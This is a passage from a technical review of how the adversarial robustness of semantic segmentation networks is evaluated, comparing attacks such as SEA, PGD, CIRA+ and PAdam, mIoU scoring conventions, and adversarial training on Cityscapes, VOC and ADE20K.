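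Averaging predictions from overlapping tiles can undo a weak attack. Suppose two tiles cover the same pixel of a car, and the attacked network gives "car" 40% in both. It gives the other 60% to "truck" in one tile and to "bus" in the other. Both predictions are wrong, but their average is 40% for "car" and 30% each for "truck" and "bus", so the pixel counts as correct. If the attack had pushed "car" down to 1% in both tiles, averaging would not have helped. Tiling should therefore raise scores most when an attack leaves many pixels only just wrong.

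Halmosi and Jelasity compared attacks without changing the network or the image processing. They attacked the released Cityscapes PSPNets with 120 steps at a radius of 0.03, using an early version of PAdam-CE and another attack called CIRA+. CIRA+ also used the Adam optimizer, but it gave only half the weight to cross-entropy and the other half to turning the backbone's features towards a random direction. The table gives the remaining mIoU in percent.

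| Training | PGD | Adam with cross-entropy | CIRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| DDC-AT | 14.3 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Mixed-batch PGD | 14.7 | 14.8 | 0.7 |

Changing only the attack's objective, without retraining or resizing, lowers DDC-AT's score from 13.0% to 0.5%. The 13.0% is almost exactly what Gu and colleagues reported for three-step SegPGD-AT on the same dataset. That network was also trained on mixed batches, so its score would probably have collapsed under a better attack too, although nobody has tested the original weights.

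How images are processed may still matter for weaker attacks. In the 2024 tests by Halmosi and colleagues, PAdam-CE reduced the same DDC-AT PSPNet to less than 2% mIoU, compared with 13.0% for the early version of the attack. The later attack took 200 steps instead of 120 and worked on whole, half-size images, whereas the earlier one processed images in separate blocks. The published results do not show how much each change contributed.

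Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that training on batches of half clean and half attacked images creates misleading gradients that especially hinder PGD. As evidence, they compare a mixed-batch PSPNet with one they trained only on attacked images. Under PGD, the mixed-batch network scored higher, 14.7% to 11.3%, but under CIRA+ it scored 0.7% while the other scored 13.8%. The mixed-batch network therefore looked more robust only under the kind of attack used in its training. ALMAProx also failed on many images to make 99% of the mixed-batch networks' pixels wrong, while the simpler DAG attack did better. Halmosi and Jelasity tested only a few networks.

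### Have the original authors replied?

Xu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded the last change to their code in October 2021. It last checked in April 2023, before the most damaging test results, from Croce and colleagues and Halmosi and colleagues, appeared, so its record cannot show whether the code was changed in response to them.

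The closest thing to a response is the first re-evaluation, *SegPGD*, which describes the released DDC-AT networks as vulnerable to strong attacks. Hengshuang Zhao, one of DDC-AT's three authors, also co-wrote *SegPGD*. There is no known reply from Gu and colleagues about their SegPGD-AT networks either. Access to their original weights, especially those of the seven-step networks, would settle most of the remaining uncertainty.

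## How many attack steps does a reliable estimate need?

On PASCAL VOC, the best available answer is 300 steps for each of three losses, because more steps barely lower the measured robustness of the one network tested this way. On Cityscapes, even 100 steps of PGD can be too few. On ADE20K, nobody appears to have published a test of step counts for an adversarially trained network. On all three datasets, the choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps.

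Researchers often use far fewer steps. In 2026, Song and colleagues compared five attacks on VOC using between 3 and 50 steps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 76 segmentation networks, limits its analysis to 20 steps, arguing from earlier work that this is enough, especially for comparing networks.

### Short attacks can rank networks wrongly

Gu and colleagues trained PSPNets on mixed batches against three-step and seven-step PGD, then attacked them with up to 100 steps at 8/255. The table gives mIoU in percent.

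| Dataset | Training attack | PGD10 | PGD20 | PGD40 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | PGD, 3 steps | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Cityscapes | PGD, 7 steps | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| VOC | PGD, 3 steps | 20.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| VOC | PGD, 7 steps | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 17.0 |

On Cityscapes, the network trained against three steps looks almost three points better after 10 attack steps. After 20 steps it is more than seven points worse, and after 100 it is almost 19 points worse. On VOC the ranking is the same at every number of steps, so the number needed depends on the dataset as well as the training.

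Estimates from 20 attack steps can also be misleading. On Cityscapes, three-step SegPGD-AT and seven-step PGD training score almost the same after 20 steps (25.2% and 24.8%), but after 100 steps SegPGD-AT drops to 13.0% and PGD training to 22.8%. On VOC, DDC-AT leads three-step PGD training by 1.7 points after 20 steps but trails it by 1.5 after 40. The benchmark's argument for 20 steps therefore fails for some adversarially trained networks. Using only 20 steps may matter less for the benchmark's own results, since attacks at 8/255 made almost all its networks fail completely.

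The three-step Cityscapes network's score more than halved between 40 and 100 attack steps, and the attack was still making progress at 100. The seven-step network's score fell by only about one point over the same range. A flat curve like this shows that one particular attack has stopped making progress, but many pixels may still be vulnerable.

On Cityscapes, increasing PGD from 6 to 120 steps halved DDC-AT's mIoU to 14.3%. Halmosi and Jelasity reduced it to nearly zero with the same 120 steps by switching to CIRA+.

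### How SEA spends its steps

Croce and colleagues designed SEA to avoid depending on one loss or one starting point. It runs APGD once with each of three losses: masked cross-entropy, the class-balanced version of it, and Jensen-Shannon. Each run has 300 steps and starts at a larger radius than the evaluation allows. If the target radius ε is 8/255, a run goes as follows:

1. Attack for 90 steps at 2ε, or 16/255.
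2. Clip the perturbation to 1.5ε, or 12/255, and continue for 90 steps.
3. Clip it to 8/255 and continue for the last 120 steps.

If a pixel has a red value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, the first stage might raise it to 134. Clipping then lowers it to 132. The second stage might leave it at 131, and clipping lowers it to 128, where the third stage begins. If the first stage had raised the value only to 125, neither clipping would have changed it. The last stage therefore starts from a pattern that was harmful at a larger radius, and the final image still stays within the limit.

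Croce and colleagues introduced the larger radii because early runs sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. Increasing the radius eventually reduced accuracy to zero, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative and that the search was causing the problem. They borrowed the method, including the 3:3:4 division of the steps, from an attack on image classifiers.

For each image, SEA keeps the result with the lowest pixel accuracy from the three runs. Choosing results to minimize mIoU is harder because the score pools pixels from all images, so SEA uses an approximate search.

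### Shrinking the radius, restarting or running longer

To test the shrinking radius, Croce and colleagues attacked their robust UPerNet on VOC at 8/255 and 12/255. They compared three ways of spending 300 steps with each loss:

- one run of 300 steps at the target radius;
- three runs of 100 steps at the target radius, each from a new random start;
- one run of 300 steps with the shrinking radius.

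The shrinking radius gave the lowest pixel accuracy in almost every case, by a wide margin at 12/255. Croce and colleagues report in their appendix that it also gave the lowest mIoU in every case. The comparison covers one network and one way of dividing the steps, so another schedule might do better.

Random starts seem to matter little for the average score. Over three seeds, SEA reduced pixel accuracy to 88.6% ± 0.1 at 4/255, 71.7% ± 0.3 at 8/255 and 28.1% ± 0.2 at 12/255. The standard deviation of mIoU was at most 0.4 points. These averages could hide larger differences on individual images, in which case keeping the worst result for each image over several restarts would lower the score. The seeds changed only the attack. Retraining a network can change its score by several points, so a small difference between two training methods is not reliable just because the attack gives consistent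 results.

### More steps or more losses?

Croce and colleagues also ran SEA on this network with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps per loss. Robustness fell substantially between 50 and 300 steps. Going from 300 to 500 lowered pixel accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 point at both 8/255 and 12/255, so they chose 300.

With the 3:3:4 division, a 50-step run takes only 20 steps at the target radius, and a 300-step run takes 120. The result therefore does not show that 300 steps of ordinary PGD would be enough.

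Adding losses helped much more than adding steps. The table gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in percent for the same network.

| Losses | Total steps | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 300 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 300 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 300 | 77.5 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon | 600 | 72.2 / 35.2 | 29.4 / 6.0 |
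| Both masked losses | 600 | 73.2 / 35.1 | 31.6 / 5.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon and class-balanced | 600 | 73.0 / 34.7 | 32.6 / 5.6 |
| All three (SEA) | 900 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 8/255, adding the other two losses to masked cross-entropy takes 600 more steps and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points and mIoU by 6.0. Extending all three runs from 300 to 500 steps also takes 600 more steps, but lowers the scores by only about another 0.1 point. At 4/255, Jensen-Shannon alone leaves 88.7% accuracy and 64.9% mIoU. SEA, which combines the three losses, lowers accuracy only to 88.6% and leaves mIoU unchanged.

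An independent test supports the estimate at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues ran their ten attacks on the same network and found 71.8% pixel accuracy, almost exactly SEA's result. Their mIoU was lower (32.8% against 34.6%), but the additional attacks may not explain the gap, because they processed the images differently and their score without an attack was also about three points lower. This agreement is better evidence than the flat step curve alone, because several of the ten attacks use different losses and optimizers.

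### ADE20K

Published results compare step counts on ADE20K for networks that were apparently trained normally. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a small SegFormer with between 3 and 100 steps, at radii from 2/255 to 12/255. CosPGD reduced its mIoU to 0.00% in 10 steps, while SegPGD had not done so after 100. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the transformer-based network Mask2Former appeared to lead at 20 steps, but the lead disappeared at 40. Neither result shows how many steps a reliable estimate needs for an adversarially trained network.

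The closest evidence for such networks comes from Croce and colleagues, who varied the attack but ran each one for 300 steps. They trained a UPerNet against two-step PGD, starting from an ordinary backbone. The trained network labelled 73.4% of pixels correctly without an attack. The table gives its pixel accuracy (%) after each attack.

| Attack | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 61.3 | 46.5 | 18.3 |
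| SegPGD | 60.9 | 41.1 | 9.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 58.8 | 29.8 | 1.8 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 59.4 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 61.5 | 33.1 | 1.6 |
| SEA | 58.5 | 27.5 | 0.8 |

At 1/255, the network keeps a quarter of its correct pixels under CosPGD but almost none under SEA. Although SEA uses three times as many steps in total, this explains little of the gap, because masked cross-entropy alone leaves only 1.1%.

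However, CosPGD and SegPGD differed from the other attacks not only in their loss but also in running at a constant radius with a fixed step size, while the others used APGD and the shrinking radius. At 1/255 the fixed step was about a quarter of the radius, which is coarse for a 300-step search. For these two attacks, Croce and colleagues also kept the image with the highest loss, which may not be the one with the most misclassified pixels. The table therefore compares complete attacks rather than losses alone, and better settings might make CosPGD and SegPGD stronger.

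### Which attack is strongest?

Halmosi and colleagues compared ten attacks on DeepLabv3 networks trained on Cityscapes. They used an earlier version of SEA with four losses: masked cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon, cross-entropy with SegPGD's weights, and a masked spherical loss, which rescales the scores at each pixel to a fixed overall length and then lowers the true class's score. This version lacked the class-balanced loss, so "SEA" can refer to different attacks in different papers.

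The table gives image-wise mIoU in percent at 8/255. PDPGD is another attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Halmosi and colleagues clipped its result to the permitted radius.

| Attack | Normal training | DDC-AT | Fully adversarial, PGD | Fully adversarial, SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
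| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| Masked spherical loss | 1.53 | 0.73 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| Cross-entropy with SegPGD weights | 1.73 | 2.81 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMAProx | 1.87 | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, larger steps | 1.04 | 20.80 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
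| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

The strongest attack depends on how the network was trained. PAdam-Cos is strongest against normal training and DDC-AT, Jensen-Shannon against fully adversarial PGD training, and PAdam-CE against fully adversarial SegPGD training. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have overestimated the robustness of at least one network.

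On both fully adversarially trained networks, the combination of attacks lowers the score by 1.3 points more than the best single attack does. This gain is legitimate even if part of it comes from luck on individual images, because a white-box attacker can also run several attacks and keep the worst result. DAG, however, can add almost nothing to the combination, because on its own it did not lower either network's score.

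Halmosi and colleagues list the same individual results under different attack names in their main table and their supplement. The names above follow the main table. The combined scores are the same in both.

### What a strong evaluation costs

SEA takes 900 double passes (one forward, one backward) through the network per image, or about 1.3 million for the 1,449 validation images of VOC. Croce and colleagues trained their VOC networks on 8,498 images for 50 epochs (passes through the dataset), with five attack steps before each update. That takes about 2.5 million double passes. Evaluating a network at one radius therefore takes roughly half as much computation as training it, and evaluating it at three radii takes more.

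Running all ten attacks takes more than twice as long as running SEA. Of the ten, the two PAdam attacks, the four-loss SEA and ALMAProx together need 2,100 steps per image. Halmosi and colleagues say the prohibitive amount of computation limited how many training variants they could study. Short attacks are therefore tempting in large benchmarks, where the attacks must be run on many networks.

An evaluator can save much of this computation by starting with cheap attacks, because only networks that survive them need the full set.

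### The missing black-box attack

The usual standard for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), these are APGD with each of two losses, Fast Adaptive Boundary, and Square. Square, a black-box attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

SEA does not include a black-box attack. Croce and colleagues left that for future work because designing an efficient one for segmentation is a research problem of its own. They acknowledge that SEA can overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradients, but say that adversarially trained networks usually do not. The DDC-AT results are a reason for caution, since adversarial images transferred from other networks did more damage to the DDC-AT networks than a short white-box attack did. SEA still broke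 the DDC-AT network that Croce and colleagues tested, so masking did not prevent the attack from working there.

*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2024) studies attackers who see only the predicted labels. Its experiments use 150 images from Cityscapes and 250 from ADE20K, and its comparison includes the Square attack. Given these small samples, a practical compromise may be to run the slow black-box attack on a subset of images and the gradient-based attacks on the whole validation set.

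### A practical protocol

No published standard covers all these problems, but the results support the following procedure for networks with a claimed robustness at radius ε:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same image size, cropping and treatment of background for every network, and report the scores without an attack. Attack the complete prediction procedure, including any averaging over tiles.
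2. **Try to break the network cheaply.** Run masked cross-entropy and PAdam-Cos on about 100 images. If pixel accuracy falls close to zero, the claim has failed and longer attacks are unnecessary.
3. **Run SEA on the full validation set.** Use all three losses, 300 steps each and the shrinking radius. Save the result of every attack on every image, so that other attacks can join the combination later.
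4. **Add attacks that work differently.** PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos change the optimizer, and CIRA+ also attacks internal features. The last is especially important for networks trained on mixed batches.
5. **Check the number of steps on a subset.** Compare 100, 300 and 500 steps per loss. If the score still falls by more than a few tenths of a point between 300 and 500, continue until it levels off. Do this separately for each dataset and type of training.
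6. **Test several radii.** *Adversarial Frontiers* cites earlier work showing that a test at one fixed radius can mistake a failed attack for robustness. Include radii large enough to bring accuracy close to zero, and count every perturbation found at a smaller radius at the larger ones too.
7. **Test without the target's gradients.** Transfer perturbations from other networks and run a black-box attack on a subset. If either does more damage than the white-box attacks on the same images, the white-box estimate is too high and needs stronger attacks.
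8. **Report the worst result for each image as an upper bound.** Give pixel accuracy and mIoU, the result of each single attack, and the number of steps, step sizes and random starts. Repeat the attack with several seeds before interpreting differences of less than a point.

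## What does mIoU under attack measure, and what does it hide?

Most of the robust mIoU scores so far are class-wise: they pool the pixels of all test images before computing each class's IoU. An attacker who works on one image at a time cannot minimize such a score directly. Suppose the network has correctly labelled all 20,000 boat pixels and all 500,000 person pixels in the test set, with no false positives for either class. If the attacker can make 5,000 background pixels in one photograph look like either class, choosing "boat" lowers that class's IoU from 100% to 80%, while choosing "person" lowers that class's IoU only to 99%. The better choice therefore depends on the other images, which the attacker is also changing. Optimizing the score directly would mean attacking all 1,449 VOC validation images together, which Croce and colleagues call intractable.

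### A bound that splits by image

Croce and colleagues instead attack a quantity that is never smaller than mIoU. For a class s, removing the false positives from the denominator can only increase the fraction:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

Here N_s, the sum of TP_s and FN_s, is the number of pixels whose correct class is s, so the right-hand side is the network's accuracy on that class. Averaging over the K classes and splitting the true positives into a count TP_si for each image i gives

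$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \sum_{i} \Big( \sum_{s} \frac{TP_{si}}{K\,N_s} \Big)$$

The correct labels determine N_s, so no attack can change it. Each image therefore contributes a separate term, which the attacker can lower without knowing anything about the other images.

The bound is the class-balanced accuracy. According to *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023), this was once the official score of the PASCAL VOC challenge. The organizers replaced it with mIoU in 2008 because class-balanced accuracy ignores false positives, so a network could raise its score by labelling too many pixels as a class.

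The earlier 10-by-10 image shows how loose the bound can be. The network labels 85 of 90 road pixels and 6 of 10 person pixels correctly, so class-balanced accuracy is 77% and mIoU is 65%. When an attack makes the network label every pixel as road, class-balanced accuracy falls to 50% and mIoU to 45%.

### From the bound to the balanced loss

In the bound, each correct pixel of class s is worth 1/N_s, apart from the constant 1/K. An attack should therefore flip correct pixels and give priority to those of rare classes. A count of correct pixels has no useful gradient, so Croce and colleagues use masked cross-entropy in its place and keep the weights:

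$$L_{MCE\text{-}Bal}(u, y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\cdot L_{CE}(u, y)$$

The pixel count N_y for each class y comes from the training images, so that the attack uses no statistics from the test set. If background covers 74% of the pixels and boats cover 1%, a correctly classified boat pixel gets 74 times the weight of a background pixel classified with the same confidence.

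This loss gave the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of 18 combinations of network and radius. It does worse where the network is still robust. On the robust VOC UPerNet at a radius of 4/255, it reduced mIoU to 67.4%, while SegPGD reduced it to 64.8%.

Because of the bound, the loss also rewards the attacker for moving a pixel out of its true class without accounting for which wrong class the pixel receives. Changing background pixels to boat may be the most efficient way to lower mIoU, as in the example above, yet the balanced loss gives background pixels the least weight.

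### Choosing the worst attack for each image

For pixel accuracy, SEA can keep the worst of its three results for each image separately. For class-wise mIoU, the best pick for one image depends on the picks for all the others. With three attacks and 1,449 images there are 3^1449 combinations, a number with almost 700 digits, so Croce and colleagues search greedily:

1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, and use its result for every image.
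2. Put the images in random order.
3. For each image, try the results of the other attacks and switch if this lowers the mIoU of the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes 5 to 10 rounds. It needs only the stored counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so it takes almost no compute compared with the attacks. It stops when switching any single image no longer lowers the score, but switching several images together might still lower it.

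Halmosi and colleagues use a simpler rule: for each image, they keep the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on that image, even when they report the class-wise score. That may not be the attack that lowers the class-wise score most. Suppose an image contains a dog of 100,000 pixels and a person of 1,000, and each class has a million pixels in the test set. One attack erases the person, and another erases half the dog. Ignoring false positives and the background, the image's mIoU is 50% after the first attack and 75% after the second, so they would keep the first. But erasing the person lowers that class's pooled IoU by only 0.1 point, while erasing half the dog lowers the dog class's by 5 points. A greedy search over the same ten attacks might therefore have given lower class-wise scores than Halmosi and colleagues report.

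*SemSegBench & DetecBench* combines attacks even more coarsely. It computes mIoU over the whole dataset under each of three attacks and takes the lowest value as its reliability measure, without selecting the worst attack for each image.

### Pooling pixels or averaging images

Halmosi and colleagues report mIoU in two forms. With n running over N images and c over C classes, they are

$$\text{class-wise} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})}$$

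$$\text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

Suppose a network under attack segments two photographs of birds, and we score only the bird class. In one, a bird fills 100,000 pixels, and the network still labels 90,000 of them correctly. In the other, the network completely misses a distant bird of 1,000 pixels. There are no false positives. The class-wise score is 90,000 / 101,000, or 89.1%, so missing the distant bird lowers it by less than one point. The image-wise score is the average of 90% and 0%, or 45%.

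If both birds were in the same photograph, the image-wise score would also be 89.1%, because it pools the pixels within each image. The image-wise score therefore reduces the advantage of large objects only when they appear in different images from small ones.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect in networks that were not under attack. On Cityscapes, with pixels pooled across all images, DeepLabv3 scored 81.5% IoU on trucks, while UNet, an older architecture that struggles with large nearby objects, scored 65.6%. When they scored each image separately and averaged the results, the two networks were almost level, at 53.9% and 53.0%. A few huge trucks close to the camera had produced most of the gap. Across 15 networks, though, the choice of score changed the overall ranking only slightly. This may not hold under attack, since an attack can harm the segmentation of some objects much more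 than others.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* records mIoU, class-balanced accuracy and pixel accuracy, and finds that the three correlate strongly. We can infer little about small objects from this correlation because, as Wang and colleagues point out, pixel accuracy favours common classes and the other two metrics favour large objects.

The image-wise formula also needs a rule for absent classes, because most classes are missing from most images. A VOC image contains on average 11.6% of the 21 classes, or about 2.4 classes including background. If a class is in neither the label map nor the prediction, its IoU is 0/0, and an evaluator has to leave it out. If the network predicts a class that is not in the image, Wang and colleagues leave it out, while earlier work that they cite gives it a score of zero.

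How the evaluator treats classes that are predicted but absent from the ground truth can affect an image's mIoU more than the attack does. Suppose an image contains only background, with an IoU of 95%, and a bird, with an IoU of 80%, so its mIoU is 87.5%. An attack then makes the network assign a few stray pixels to five other classes and changes almost nothing else. If the evaluator leaves those five classes out of the average, the score stays at about 87.5%. If the evaluator counts each of them as zero, the score falls to 175 / 7, or 25%. Halmosi and colleagues do not say which convention they use.

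### Do robust networks sacrifice small objects?

Halmosi and colleagues ran their ten attacks at 8/255 on two robust UPerNets that Croce and colleagues had trained on VOC. They call these networks SEA-AT, although the training attack was PGD. The table gives each score in percent, first on clean images and then under attack.

| Score | SEA-AT-Tiny (smaller backbone) | SEA-AT-Small (larger backbone) |
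|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 / 71.84 | 93.10 / 70.57 |
| Pixel accuracy, no background | 86.39 / 52.99 | 88.53 / 55.50 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.09 / 32.79 | 73.53 / 32.66 |
| Class-wise mIoU, no background | 79.68 / 43.14 | 81.76 / 43.76 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 / 13.20 | 75.11 / 12.89 |
| Image-wise mIoU, no background | 42.29 / 7.31 | 43.48 / 7.51 |

On clean images, the class-wise and image-wise scores are nearly equal. Under attack, the class-wise score is about two and a half times the image-wise score. Halmosi and colleagues also compared these networks with a PSPNet they trained only on SegPGD examples. Its image-wise score under attack is 13.3%, almost the same as SEA-AT-Tiny's, but its class-wise score is only 5.9%.

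They conclude that the SEA-AT networks preserve large objects under attack but lose small ones. The predicted maps for two bird photographs support this. The attacks delete the small birds completely, while much of the large bird survives, especially on SEA-AT-Tiny. The conclusion is plausible because a small object has few pixels and the network relies on its surroundings to label them, so an attacker has more ways to change those labels. The usual training loss also averages over pixels, so a small object adds little to it.

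But their own supplement suggests that most of the gap has another cause. One of the ten attacks barely affects SEA-AT-Tiny's pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU but makes its image-wise score collapse. The table shows the scores of three VOC networks under this attack, again with clean scores first.

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-AT-Tiny | 92.8 / 92.4 | 72.1 / 69.1 | 74.1 / 20.0 |
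| Normally trained UPerNet, same backbone size | 93.1 / 41.5 | 72.5 / 17.0 | 73.3 / 9.3 |
| PSPNet, mixed-batch PGD | 91.2 / 72.6 | 66.7 / 27.0 | 68.5 / 41.6 |

For SEA-AT-Tiny, this weak attack accounts for 54 of the 61 points of image-wise mIoU that all ten attacks remove together. Lost objects can hardly explain so large a drop. Since 92.4% of all pixels are correct, the background must be largely intact, with an IoU of about 90%. An average image contains about 2.4 classes, including the background. If the score covered only the classes present in each image, the background alone would keep it at roughly 37%, even if every object in every image were lost.

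Stray predictions could explain the fall if Halmosi and colleagues assign a score of zero to any class that is predicted but absent from the image. A few wrong pixels in several classes would then sharply lower the image-wise score but barely change the other scores. An inconsistency between the clean and attacked calculations could have the same effect. Their code is public, so one could count the predicted classes in each attacked image to help settle this.

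Under this attack, the normally trained UPerNet also has a higher class-wise score than image-wise score, whereas the PSPNet's image-wise score is higher. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the architecture, or on how Halmosi and colleagues evaluated the UPerNets, at least as much as on adversarial training.

The comparison with the SegPGD-trained PSPNet also has a problem, because that network reaches only 23.3% class-wise mIoU on clean images and so misses most objects before any attack. Its image-wise mIoU is higher, at 36.1%, largely because the background has a weight of about 41% in the image-wise score of an average VOC image but only 1/21 (4.8%) in the class-wise score.

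So the evidence that these networks lose small objects first is mostly example images, and the gap between 33% and 13% does not measure how strong the effect is. A direct test would group objects by size and report the share of each group's pixels that the network still labels correctly under attack. Scores for individual objects would also help. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes an instance-level IoU from Cordts and colleagues, which adjusts each pixel's weight for the size of its object, and proposes another measure that scores every object separately. Wang and colleagues approximate such a score by dividing a class's false positives among its objects in proportion to their size.

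### The background

A network that labels every pixel as background reaches 74% pixel accuracy on the VOC validation images. The PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on PGD examples reaches 79.3% on clean images, about five points more, but only 40.6% on foreground pixels. Under attack, its accuracy is 39.3% on all pixels and 8.2% on foreground pixels. Most of its apparent robustness therefore comes from background pixels. The SEA-AT networks still label more than half of the foreground pixels correctly under attack, so their robustness covers objects as well.

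Leaving out the background can raise a score. SEA-AT-Tiny's class-wise mIoU under attack rises from 32.8% to 43.1% because the evaluation no longer counts errors where the network extends an object into the background or predicts a nonexistent object there. In a street scene, a false pedestrian on an unlabelled patch would not lower the score.

On clean images, the image-wise score falls from 74.1% to 42.3% when Halmosi and colleagues leave out the background, although the class-wise score rises. One likely cause is that the background still counts as a class in the average, with a score of zero. Replacing a background score of 95% with zero would lower the score of an average VOC image by about 39 points, more than enough to explain the fall. Image-wise scores with and without background should therefore not be compared.

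Croce and colleagues train with background as a class because an attacker can alter any pixel. To test how this affects performance on ADE20K, they trained two normal UPerNets, one on the 150 standard classes and one on those plus background, and scored both on the 150 classes alone. Pixel accuracy was 80.4% without the extra class and 80.2% with it, and mIoU was 43.8% for both. With two-step adversarial training from a robust backbone, adding the class lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and mIoU by 0.3 points.

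The scoring rule affects the results much more than the training does. When the score includes the background, the normal network with 151 classes drops from 80.2% accuracy and 43.8% mIoU to 75.5% and 41.1%. A reader who compares these ADE20K results with the usual 150-class scores would wrongly attribute the 4.7-point gap in accuracy to the network.

### Why scores from different papers do not match

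The research groups also prepare the images differently:

| Evaluation | VOC images | Cityscapes images | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Gu and colleagues | Overlapping tiles | Overlapping tiles | Yes, where tiles overlap |
| Croce and colleagues | Resized to 512 × 512, then the central 473 × 473 pixels | Not used | No |
| Halmosi and colleagues | Whole image, one side scaled to 512 | Whole image at 1,024 × 512 | No |

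Resizing, cropping and tiling images can each change the mIoU. Resizing to a square distorts a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, and the central crop then removes about 15% of the area, including any small objects near the edges. Halving the width and height of a Cityscapes image shrinks a distant pedestrian from 1,000 pixels to 250, while tiling keeps objects larger.

Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both use mirrored copies only for clean images. This raises the clean score but not the attacked one, so the attack does not cause all of the drop between them.

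Even a single paper can leave the procedure unclear. Halmosi and colleagues write in their main text that they scale the longer side of each VOC image to 512 pixels, but in their supplement that they scale the shorter side. For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, scaling the shorter side produces about 78% more pixels than scaling the longer side.

A difference of a few points between two papers can therefore come entirely from image preparation, the treatment of background or the rule for combining attacks. Clean scores for the same released network reveal part of the problem, as with the eight-point gap for DDC-AT. Subtracting that gap from the attacked scores does not correct them, because tiling and resizing can affect clean and attacked images differently. A fair comparison requires evaluating both networks with the same code.

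## Does training on stronger segmentation attacks make networks more robust?

Adversarial training works best when its attack comes close to the worst perturbation for the current network. Plain PGD often fails to do this on segmentation, so training with a stronger attack should give a more robust network for the same number of steps. Papers from 2022, 2025 and 2026 report this result, each with a new attack, but they mostly tested their networks with weak attacks, and the gains shrank when another group measured them. Croce and colleagues saw no gain from training with their own stronger losses. The best support comes from a small experiment by Halmosi and colleagues, which used stronger tests.

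### SegPGD in the training loop

Gu and colleagues kept the mixed-batch recipe of Xu and colleagues and changed only the attack. SegPGD's pixel weights therefore affect only the perturbations, and the network still trains with ordinary cross-entropy. In a three-step attack, correctly classified pixels have weights of 1, 0.83 and 0.67 in successive steps, and misclassified pixels have weights of 0, 0.17 and 0.33.

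The gains over PGD training vary widely. On Cityscapes, training with SegPGD instead of PGD raised PSPNet's mIoU under PGD100 from 3.95% to 13.04% with three attack steps during training, but only from 22.80% to 23.13% with seven. On VOC, the gain was 0.6 points with three steps and 2.3 with seven. Seven steps of PGD may already be enough to find most of what SegPGD finds on Cityscapes, but that would not explain the VOC results.

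The nine-point gain on Cityscapes may be largely due to a weak baseline. The network that Xu and colleagues released for the same three-step recipe kept 14.7% in a similar test, more than SegPGD-AT did. The VOC gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. Gu and colleagues averaged two runs per method, and mixed-batch PSPNets on VOC had a standard deviation of 3.2 points in the earlier tests by Xu and colleagues.

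Gu and colleagues write that SegPGD training makes networks more robust than PGD training does under every attack they tried, but their results contain an exception. When BIM limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest value, the PGD-trained PSPNets on VOC scored 1.4 points higher with three training steps and 2.1 points higher with seven.

### RP-PGD: three regions and blurred classes

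Zhang and colleagues, who presented RP-PGD at the 2025 AAAI conference, consider SegPGD's division into correct and wrong pixels too coarse. They use three regions:

- The true region contains pixels that the network has labelled correctly on the clean image and after every attack step so far.
- The boundary region contains pixels that were correct at first but became wrong at some step. They stay in this region even if they become correct again.
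- The false region contains pixels that were already wrong on the clean image.

At step i of N, the cross-entropy of a pixel in each region has the weight

$$\lambda_{true} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{boundary} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{false} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

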